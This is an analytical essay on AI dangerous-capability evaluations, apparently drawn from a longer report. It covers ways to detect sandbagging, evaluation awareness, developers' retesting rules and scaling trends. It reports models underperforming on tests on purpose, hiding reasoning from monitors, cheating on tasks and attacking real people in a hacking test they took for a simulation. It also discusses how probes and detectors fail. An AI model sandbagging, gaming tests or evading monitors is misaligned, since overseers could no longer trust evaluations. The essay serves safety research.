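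Honest models improved too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on the science test, so the blue team kept accusing it of underperforming on purpose. The reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe because the computer opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the winning moves.

These false positives matter less for an inability argument than they did in the game. If training has brought out what a model can do, the developer can use the higher score whether or not the model was sandbagging before. The score may be too high, since Oak had been hiding only 13 points and some of its gain must have come from something else, but overestimating a model's ability errs on the side of caution.

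A more serious limitation is that the training sometimes had to use the same kind of task as the test. Training Cedar on one science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, but Oak, which sandbagged only on hacking, improved very little at hacking when trained on other tasks. So a developer can't count on training with harmless tasks to remove sandbagging on hazardous ones, and may not have a correct solution to a hazardous task to train on.

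The game had only one blue team and two difficult sandbaggers, both from the same base model. Its models also underperformed automatically, without choosing to. A model that chose to sandbag might have to reason about it in writing, where a monitor could catch it, but it might also resist the training that worked on Cedar and Oak.

### How often do models suspect a test?

To mislead testers on purpose, a model has to tell tests apart from real use. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's tools for reading internal states indicated that Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that this suspicion was highest in the most important scenarios, such as those about resisting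 shutdown.

Anthropic reported a narrower measure for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), LessWrong user cheema objects that Anthropic said little about whether these choices made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

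The highest figure comes from AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, published in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated. The rise from 29% to 43% to 96% isn't a trend in any one quantity, because considering that possibility is much weaker than letting it shape a choice.

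A model that suspects a test also needs a reason to do worse before it will sandbag, and many such models have no such reason or act on a different one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a hacking test. In replays, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and attacked them. If anything, its suspicion led it to show more of its capabilities.

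A model can also behave better when it thinks it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), another LessWrong user, peralice, told Claude Fable 5.2 that a task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. It then cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in one environment, and cheating less is different from hiding an ability. But it is evidence against assuming that a current model will act the same way inside and outside a test.

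The 96% figure would be more worrying if we knew that Mythos 5.2 rarely suspected a test in ordinary use. Sandbagging misleads testers only to the extent that the model can tell tests from ordinary use. A model that suspected tests everywhere, and held back each time, would perform as poorly for an attacker as for a tester.

Even a fairly good ability to tell them apart might not be enough. Suppose a capable model always fails when it recognizes a test, and otherwise succeeds half the time. If it recognizes 80% of tests, independently of one another, it will pass one in ten. Its chance of failing forty in a row is then only 1.5%. If it recognizes 99%, the chance is 82%:

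0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015, and 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Testers can therefore gain a lot from a modest number of tests that the model takes for real work, but they can lose much of that benefit as models get better at recognizing tests.

### Can a developer rule sandbagging out?

Balesni and colleagues describe three ways to argue that a model isn't sandbagging. The developer can take measures that prevent it, monitor the model for signs that it intends to, or argue that the model is incapable of it.

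Fine-tuning on correct solutions is the main preventive measure, and the auditing game supports it. Fine-tuning works only if the model can't resist the training, and Balesni and colleagues thought in 2024 that deliberate resistance might be far beyond the systems of the time. They also describe a subtler problem with long tasks such as hacking. The model is trained on steps that someone else took, but during the test it continues from its own steps. If it detects the difference, it might underperform again.

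Training can also fail if the examples leave out whatever makes the model hold back. In a November 2026 study, Soopal and colleagues trained small models to fail math problems whenever the prompt announced an outside audit. They then fine-tuned one of them on 50 correct solutions to problems without the announcement, and its accuracy on problems with the announcement fell from 4% to 1%. The training examples covered only a situation in which the model was already trying. Cedar, by contrast, held back by default, so the blue team's training examples matched the situation in which it sandbagged. A tester who doesn't know what triggers the sandbagging should make the training examples as similar as possible to the whole test, including its instructions and software.

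Looking inside the model has given mixed results. Soopal and colleagues' probes separated their sandbagging model perfectly from the original, but also flagged 99% of the examples from models fine-tuned without any sandbagging, because the probes had learned to detect fine-tuning. Probes trained to tell sandbaggers from similar honest models worked within one training run, but met the standard set beforehand on only one of five new runs. The study also shows why a detector needs more than one trial. A statistical comparison of the model's answers with and without the announcement scored 0.978 at first, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After two rounds of retraining the model to remove the differences, the comparison scored 0.560, though the model still sandbagged.

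Niyigaba and colleagues, also in November 2026, had more success with sandbagging they had prompted. They told four models to answer honestly, then gave them reasons to answer wrongly. As the models answered, they mapped which attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text, varied together. Groups of heads were less closely connected during sandbagging in all four models. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off random ones, and it lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. But to draw the map, they had to know when the model was sandbagging, which a tester of an unfamiliar model is trying to find out. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that a bad actor could use its account of the mechanism to train sandbagging that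 resists auditors.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning is the most direct way to catch a decision to sandbag, provided the model has to write the decision down. That condition is becoming less certain. GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's account of the AISI results. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that needs long reasoning, but deciding to fail a test may not need much reasoning.

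Testers can also check whether a score is suspiciously low given the model's general ability. Balesni and colleagues suggest testing models at regular steps of increasing ability, so that a sudden drop or plateau stands out. The blue team's mistake about Yew shows that a model can score poorly without underperforming on purpose.

### Too weak to sandbag?

The remaining reply is that the model can't sandbag. To underperform on purpose, it would have to recognize the test, see a reason to fail, and fail convincingly. If the model fails tests of these abilities, a developer could conclude that its failures at hacking were genuine too.

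But the argument that a model can't sandbag is itself an inability argument, so it needs its own Elicitation premise. The model may also have sandbagged on the tests of whether it could sandbag. The developer could try to show that it was incapable of that, but only with another test that the model might fail on purpose. Balesni and colleagues recognize this problem in a footnote, where they rule out using a model's inability to sandbag to defend tests of the abilities that sandbagging requires.

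The regress stops if the developer has some evidence other than failed tests. For a small, old model, knowledge of its size and training may be enough, because nobody has a good reason to expect it to plan strategically. Fine-tuning can also help, if the model still fails after training that would have brought out the ability in a model known to have it. The argument is hard to make for current frontier models. If a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, it has shown one of the abilities that the developer needs it to lack.

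Even where the argument succeeds, it covers only sandbagging that the model chooses. A developer can also train a model to underperform, as the red team did with Cedar and Oak, even if the model is too simple to plan a deception itself. An outside reviewer who suspected this would have to fine-tune the model or inspect its training records.

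## Does a negative result for one model carry over to its successors?

A developer that uses the right tests, brings out a model's full ability and rules out sandbagging may have good reason to think that the model cannot carry out an attack. That evidence is about the tested model, but the developer will have a retrained version within weeks and a new model within months. Full testing is slow and needs scarce specialists, so developers' policies let them skip some of it when a new model is similar enough to one they have already tested. The policies differ in what they count as similar.

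### When developers retest

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had an unusually explicit rule that a model needed a comprehensive assessment only if a quicker check found it "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A model met this standard if it showed an improvement of "4x or more in Effective Compute" on automated tests in risk-relevant fields, or if six months' worth of better fine-tuning, prompting and agent software had accumulated. A model that met neither condition needed "no further testing".

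Effective compute, like Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain, expresses an improvement as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. A series of small improvements would eventually trigger a new assessment, because the comparison was always with the last comprehensively tested model.

A later version of the policy gives an illustrative rate of progress of 9x a year, from three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient. At that rate, a 4x improvement takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month condition would come first. If progress doubled to 81x a year, 4x would take less than four months:

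log 4 / log 9 ≈ 0.63 years, and log 4 / log 81 ≈ 0.32 years.

Anthropic also made informal forecasts of how much the results would improve with further training and elicitation before the next round of assessments. In a footnote, it called this an open research question and said it would try to improve the forecasts "so that they can be relied upon for risk judgments". The six-month condition was also makeshift. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no measure of the gains from better prompts and software.

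The first version of the policy had required testing every three months and a sixfold buffer between current models and the threshold. Anthropic relaxed both requirements in October 2024. According to the changelog to version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), testing every three months had left teams too little time to improve the tests, and the science of evaluation was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". Version 3.0 dropped the fixed triggers. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those already covered.

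Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) keeps this approach. It also requires an analysis within 30 days if Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analyzed. Similar models can share one analysis if Anthropic justifies the grouping. The policy doesn't quantify "significantly", which lets Anthropic respond to changes that a formula would miss but makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a new analysis is due.

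Google relies more on advance warning. In its first framework, Google DeepMind (2024) planned "early warning evaluations", run often enough "that we have notice before that threshold is reached". The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets alert thresholds for its critical capability levels. An alert threshold should flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is a safety buffer.

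Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. For later versions, it first checks for a material change in capability, considering the model's provenance, size, modality (such as text or images) and scores on general benchmarks. It repeats the full assessment only if it finds such a change that could also undermine the case that the risks are acceptable. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds.

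A developer may also move a threshold after a model reaches it, if the model still seems far from the critical level. That is reasonable if the threshold was too cautious. But a developer under pressure to release could move it for worse reasons, so the evidence that the model is still far from the critical level should come from something other than the test on which it reached the threshold.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

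The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out a more formal comparison. Its safety chapter lets a provider treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a safe reference model. The provider makes the comparison separately for each type of risk, so a model could qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

A model can serve as the reference if:

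- it was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office;
- the provider has enough visibility into its architecture, capabilities, propensities, safeguards and the tools and access it has;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The code assumes that a provider has enough visibility into its own models. It assumes the same for someone else's model only if the provider has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. Otherwise, the provider has to show that it knows enough about the model.

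The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

- the provider foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm;
- it scores no higher than the reference on relevant, state-of-the-art, "light-weight" benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk;
- the provider knows of no difference that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk materially, and has no other grounds to think the risk is higher.

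The provider must allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for whatever it doesn't know about the reference model.

If the new model qualifies, the provider does not have to arrange independent external evaluations for that risk before release, or give outside evaluators free access afterward. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. It does not have to publish a summary of the report, or of its safety framework if all its models qualify. It must still give the AI Office a written justification of the comparison. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped.

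METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might apply this. The developer would use lighter tests to confirm that the model "remains within established bounds", reduce external evaluation, and keep watching for unexpected abilities. During development, it would run light tests whenever a trigger is reached, such as each doubling of effective compute.

The clause is more cautious than a rule based on one score, because a provider that knows of a dangerous difference can't ignore it even if the benchmarks match. Its weakest part is the exemption for older models. A model released before the code came out (July 10, 2025, according to the European Commission) can serve as the reference without having gone through the code's full assessment, as long as there is no reason to think it unsafe. If its developer failed to bring out a dangerous ability in 2025,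 a similar model released later could have the same ability and still be judged safe by comparison.

Small increases could also add up. Suppose a provider treats one point on a benchmark as negligible and compares each new model with the one before. After ten models, the score could be ten points higher without any single comparison showing a meaningful change. Requiring newer reference models to have undergone the full assessment should prevent this, as long as regulators don't accept an assessment with exempted parts as complete.

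### Similar in what respect?

| Rule | What makes a new model similar enough | What the developer can skip |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Less than a 4x gain in effective compute, and less than six months of better elicitation | A comprehensive assessment |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Not "significantly more capable" than models it has publicly analyzed | A separate analysis between Risk Reports |
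| Google | No material change, judged by provenance, size, modality and general benchmarks | Another full assessment of a later version |
| Samwald and colleagues | No new risk scenario, higher benchmark score or known difference that would raise the risk | External evaluations and some reporting |

According to Block, a similarity can support one prediction but not another, so we need to ask whether the similarity each rule relies on is connected to the hazardous ability.

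Similar general scores are weak grounds for applying a negative result to a successor when the hazard depends on specific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but had far less knowledge of dangerous biology. A developer that used a filtered model as its reference and then trained an unfiltered successor might see almost no change on general benchmarks and wrongly conclude that the successor also lacked this knowledge. Under the EU clause, the change in training data would count as a known difference if the provider recognized that it mattered.

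A shared architecture doesn't guarantee that the result carries over either. McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT had the same architecture and scored nearly the same on the standard test, but performed very differently outside it. A successor might also attack by a route that the reference model rarely used, as in the example of models that use new or published software flaws. An equally bad score would then be weaker evidence of inability.

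The rules work best when the new model is smaller or weaker than the reference model and the developer made both in much the same way. Together, these conditions give a reason, besides the matching scores, to expect the new model to fail where the old one did. But developers most want to know about more capable successors, and whether a negative result carries over to those depends on how abilities grow.

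### Smooth trends

The best evidence for projecting to a stronger model comes from how well language models predict text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured this by the loss, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the words that actually come next. They found that when researchers make good use of the computing power *C*, the loss *L* falls along a simple curve:

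L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by about 11%, and four times as much by about 7%. Some of the trends in the paper held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that OpenAI used the same kind of curve to predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

The formula projects loss very well, but it doesn't show which abilities a model will gain when its loss falls by 7%. OpenAI did use much smaller models to predict GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems. It also described a task, judging a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, on which models had been getting worse as they grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

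Abilities also tend to rise together. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analyzed dozens of public models and found that three factors accounted for about 97% of the variation in their scores on standard benchmarks. The first, roughly general ability, accounted for about 80%. They could also use GPT-4's scores on simpler tests to predict how well it would work as an agent.

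If hazardous abilities depend on the same few factors, a developer can learn a lot about a successor from benchmarks that are easy to run. But the 97% describes those benchmarks and those models. Models could differ greatly in a rare piece of knowledge that matters for one attack, with hardly any effect on the total. General scores can also overestimate what a model can do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general capabilities index. Overestimating a model would make a developer too cautious, but both problems arise because a general index is only loosely connected to a particular kind of work.

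### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure is more directly relevant because it concerns whole tasks. It is a time horizon like AISI's, but for a 50% success rate instead of 80%. The horizon of the best models has grown exponentially for several years. METR (2026) revised its estimates in January, increasing the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The revised estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, down from 165.

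The trend describes the best models from all companies, and individual models can depart from it. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The record then was about five hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5. As Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote in March, METR had since estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after its predecessor. Ten more months of doubling every four months would take 12 hours to about 68:

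12 × 2^(10/4) ≈ 68.

Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative. The evidence from this one model is weaker than it looks, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower end is barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5. But that uncertainty also makes it harder to show that a model is safely below a threshold.

The interval was so wide because the models had solved most of the tasks. In February, METR (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated. By June, METR could not give a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 if it counted as success. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is equivalent to a year and a half of progress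 at one doubling every four months. Uncertainty about one model can therefore be larger than the change a developer expects before its next round of tests.

METR updated the measure again in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. A trend in coding therefore shouldn't be projected onto every kind of work. Hacking is closer to coding than to work that depends on judgment, since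 an attacker can usually check whether an exploit worked.

The same multiple of human time can also mean different increases in difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rose steadily for longer ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that sets its safety margin as a ratio of task times should check which times the margin spans, because a small improvement in the model could eliminate a tenfold margin between 3 and 30 minutes.

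The speed of progress can change too. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate of this speedup for Anthropic's own models, though the cause is still uncertain. If the estimate is right, the models now improve as much on those benchmarks in six months as they previously did in about eleven. A testing interval that was safe at the old pace may now be too long.

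### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded. They called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and concluded that extrapolating from smaller models' results would not predict such abilities. GPT-3 models, for example, showed almost no ability to add three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters. If hazardous abilities behave like this, failures by smaller models are weak evidence that the next model will fail too.

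Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often come from the scoring. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, but when they gave partial credit, the same models improved smoothly. More than 92% of the reported emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two ways of scoring, both of which turn gradual improvement into sharp steps.

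The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network attack, shows how this could happen with a hazardous task. If a model has the same chance of completing each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing the whole attack is that number multiplied by itself 32 times:

| Success on each step | Success on all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 97% | 38% |
| 99% | 72% |

An evaluation that recorded only completed attacks would show almost no successes until the model got each step right about 90% of the time, and then a sudden rise. Counting correct steps would reveal the improvement before that rise.

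Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a sudden rise in a score needn't mean a sudden change in the model. This helps forecasting, because testers can choose a measure that gives earlier warning. The jump can still be dangerous, because the harm to a victim depends on whether the attacker gets in. If a model's success rate on each step of a 32-step attack rises from 90% to 97%, and the steps are independent, the model becomes about eleven times as likely to complete the attack.

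Better scoring does not remove every jump in performance. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that scores on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Testers also cannot find a smooth measure for a task they have not identified, such as an attack nobody has thought of.

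### From under 1% to 70% in eight months

A negative result can go out of date within months. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments where it must work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. With software adapted to OpenAI's models, it scored 100%.

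A developer that tested its best model in March would have been right that it couldn't do these tasks, but badly wrong to project that failure to models released over the following year. Testing every six months would have meant a new test in September, but the model that succeeded might still have come later. The developer would then have had to decide how much the September result showed about models released in November.

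ARC-AGI-3 is a public challenge that companies have an obvious reason to work on, so a hazardous ability that nobody is trying to improve might grow more slowly. But developers are trying hard to improve coding and long-term planning, which also help with hacking. The March and November scores don't show whether progress between them was sudden or steady, though the difference would have mattered little to a developer relying on the March result.

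### New training methods and the dispute over perplexity

A trend can also break because developers change how they make models. OpenAI trained its o1 model with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a mathematics exam for strong high school students, while GPT-4o, released only four months earlier, solved 12%. Anyone who predicted the performance of GPT-4o's successor from the usual effect of a little more pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue text, would have expected a much smaller gain.

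Anthropic's old trigger had a related weakness. The policy defined effective compute by a pretrained model's performance, and Anthropic planned to track it during pretraining. That left mainly the six-month condition to cover gains from later training, and it measured only elapsed time. Neither condition was designed to detect a new method that brought several years' worth of improvement in one month.

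The same problem is at the center of a dispute between the two companies. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with stronger safeguards required to pass each one. The Next Web, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), reports that their suggested yardstick is perplexity. This is another way of expressing loss:

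perplexity = e^L.

A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, and a lower perplexity is better.

Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling paper, who is now at Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on the problem with others, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push developers toward more reinforcement learning. That seems likely, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

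Like scaling laws, perplexity is attractive because it changes smoothly and developers can forecast it. Kaplan objects that perplexity no longer captures the most important part of a model's progress. The objection applies to retesting as well as to limits. Two models with equal perplexity could differ greatly in how well they plan an attack, so equal perplexity would be a poor reason to skip the tests.

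### Can lesser abilities give a warning?

A developer can watch for precursor capabilities, the lesser abilities that should appear first, instead of predicting exactly what a successor will do. Anthropic's version 2.2 policy did this for automated AI research. The lower of its two thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic considered it enough to show that a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once a model could do them, Anthropic would begin testing for the full thresholds.

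This precursor is better supported than most. A researcher's job includes many software tasks of that length, so a model that can't do them can't do the whole job. The ability to do these tasks also seems to have come first, by at least eight months. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours by January 2026. In September, METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

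Such a precursor is harder to find for help with a biological weapon. A model might be bad at planning experiments and still supply the one fact that a skilled attacker lacks. Barnett and Thiergart's doubt about whether danger requires the precursors is much stronger here, because the precursor usually comes first but isn't part of the task.

Even a necessary precursor has to appear early enough. If the precursor is a task of length *P*, the hazard a task of length *H*, and horizons double every *D* months, the warning time is:

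D × log₂(H / P).

Suppose the precursor takes a person 4 hours and the hazardous task takes 32. The horizon has to double three times to get from one to the other, which gives a year's warning if it doubles every four months and six months' warning if it doubles every two. In the second case, a developer that tests every six months might find both abilities at once.

Poor elicitation can reduce the warning time in the same way. AISI's figures suggest that testing with a small token budget can understate a model's horizon on hacking tasks by a factor of about 7, or nearly three doublings. At four months per doubling, that is about eleven months of the twelve-month warning, so a developer that thought it had a year to prepare would have only a few weeks.

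Precursor tests also stop being useful as models improve. Developers could once argue that a model couldn't automate research because it failed two-hour software tasks, but they can't argue this for a model that completes five-hour tasks. They then need a harder precursor, and each replacement is closer to the hazard and so gives less warning. Anthropic's current threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI progress as a whole has doubled in speed, which a set of task results can't establish. By the time the doubling shows up in the data, some of the progress the warning was meant to precede may already have happened.

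## What has happened when developers tried to rule capabilities out?

At first, developers could usually rule out a capability by pointing to low scores. Around the beginning of 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". They failed for one threshold within only a few months, but developers were still making them for others in November 2026, using different evidence.

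### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. Its policy required safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic therefore had to decide whether either model could do this. The ASL-3 safeguards include tighter security for the model's weights, as well as separate models, called classifiers, that block dangerous questions and answers.

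Anthropic's system card for the two models, a report on their tests and safeguards, distinguishes rule-out tests, where a poor result is supposed to mean that a model is below the threshold, from rule-in tests, where a good result is supposed to mean that it is above. Most of the tests were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests are harder to run and typically need human volunteers.

In the main trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic defines uplift as a group's score divided by the control group's score.

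| Test | Anthropic's marks | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons planning trial | Acceptable risk up to 2.8x; significant extra risk from 5x | 1.70x | 2.53x |
| First long virology task | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
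| Virology exam with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

Opus 4's uplift was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule the capability out. That was sensible with such small groups. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same plans would have put Opus 4 over the limit:

63 / 25 ≈ 2.5, and 63 / 22 ≈ 2.9.

The upper mark of 5x was badly chosen because no model could have reached it. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4x. Anthropic gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible, because the largest possible gain was 75 points.

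Anthropic also had reasons for the decision besides the test results. It explains in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, it decided to give its next top model stronger safeguards even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It expected models to reach the threshold soon and wanted practice with the safeguards. The tests of Opus 4 gave it no reason to change its mind, and some outside testers reported that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tried before. Anthropic never concluded that Opus 4 was over the threshold. It said it was still evaluating this and might remove the safeguards if it found that the model was not.

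Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without ASL-3 safeguards, on weaker grounds than the system card suggests. On both virology tasks, Sonnet 4 scored between the rule-out and rule-in marks, where Anthropic's own rules called for more evaluation. Anthropic noted that the model was below the rule-in mark, but that isn't enough to rule the capability out. The better evidence was the 1.70x uplift and Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 performed about as well as Sonnet 3.7 and clearly worse than Opus 4. The uplift figure came from an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the one it released.

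### Did the published results support the conclusions?

In June 2025, Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticized the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its main complaint was that the companies published scores, many of them high, and then stated that the model was safe without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. In the terms of the numbered argument, they gave Result and left out most of the case for Proxies.

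OpenAI reported four biology tests for its o3 model. The model did well on the first and matched or substantially beat human experts on the others, yet OpenAI judged it below the High threshold. Stein-Perlman thought the results seemed to suggest that o3 did have dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it gave no human scores for comparison and didn't say what result would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a less capable model can still be dangerous. Stein-Perlman also called two of Anthropic's thresholds absurd, including the one for the planning trial.

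The other complaint was about elicitation. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Sonnet 3.7, although METR had already got 0.51 from its predecessor. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. These examples show that a published score could be far too low, but Stein-Perlman chose them because they were bad, so they don't show how large the typical error was.

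One commenter said the cyber results were even less reliable than Stein-Perlman thought, because Sonnet 4 could already find previously unknown flaws in real software. Another defended the high thresholds, arguing that tests don't require a model to remember and learn over long periods, as real work does, so a company can reasonably wait for extremely high scores before it worries. This is a fair reason not to treat a high score as proof of danger, but such a score doesn't show that the model is safe either, so the company needs other evidence of safety.

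A company may have better reasons for its conclusions than it publishes. Anthropic withholds some score thresholds and results from its weapons-related tests because they are sensitive, and gives the complete assessment to outside testers. This answers part of the criticism, but it doesn't help the public decide whether to believe the conclusion. The need for secrecy also doesn't justify publishing a score without explaining what it means.

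### OpenAI's precautionary rating

Stein-Perlman quotes OpenAI as saying that several of its biology tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a capability that would put them over the High threshold. In July 2025, OpenAI stopped trying to rule out this capability for its most capable products. It treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology and chemistry, and did the same with the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August. In both system cards, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice this kind of help but was taking a precautionary approach.

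In the same month that it released GPT-5, however, OpenAI concluded from its fine-tuning study that gpt-oss was below High. The two decisions are consistent. OpenAI could monitor and filter what people did with GPT-5, so it could add safeguards without settling whether the model was dangerous. It needed an inability argument to justify publishing the gpt-oss weights, because it could not filter copies running on other people's computers.

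### From exam scores to the laboratory

Neither company knew how much a model with high scores on biology tests would help someone working in a laboratory. Ho and Berg (2025) raised this question in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, soon after the release of Opus 4. The best direct evidence is the laboratory trial with 153 participants that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

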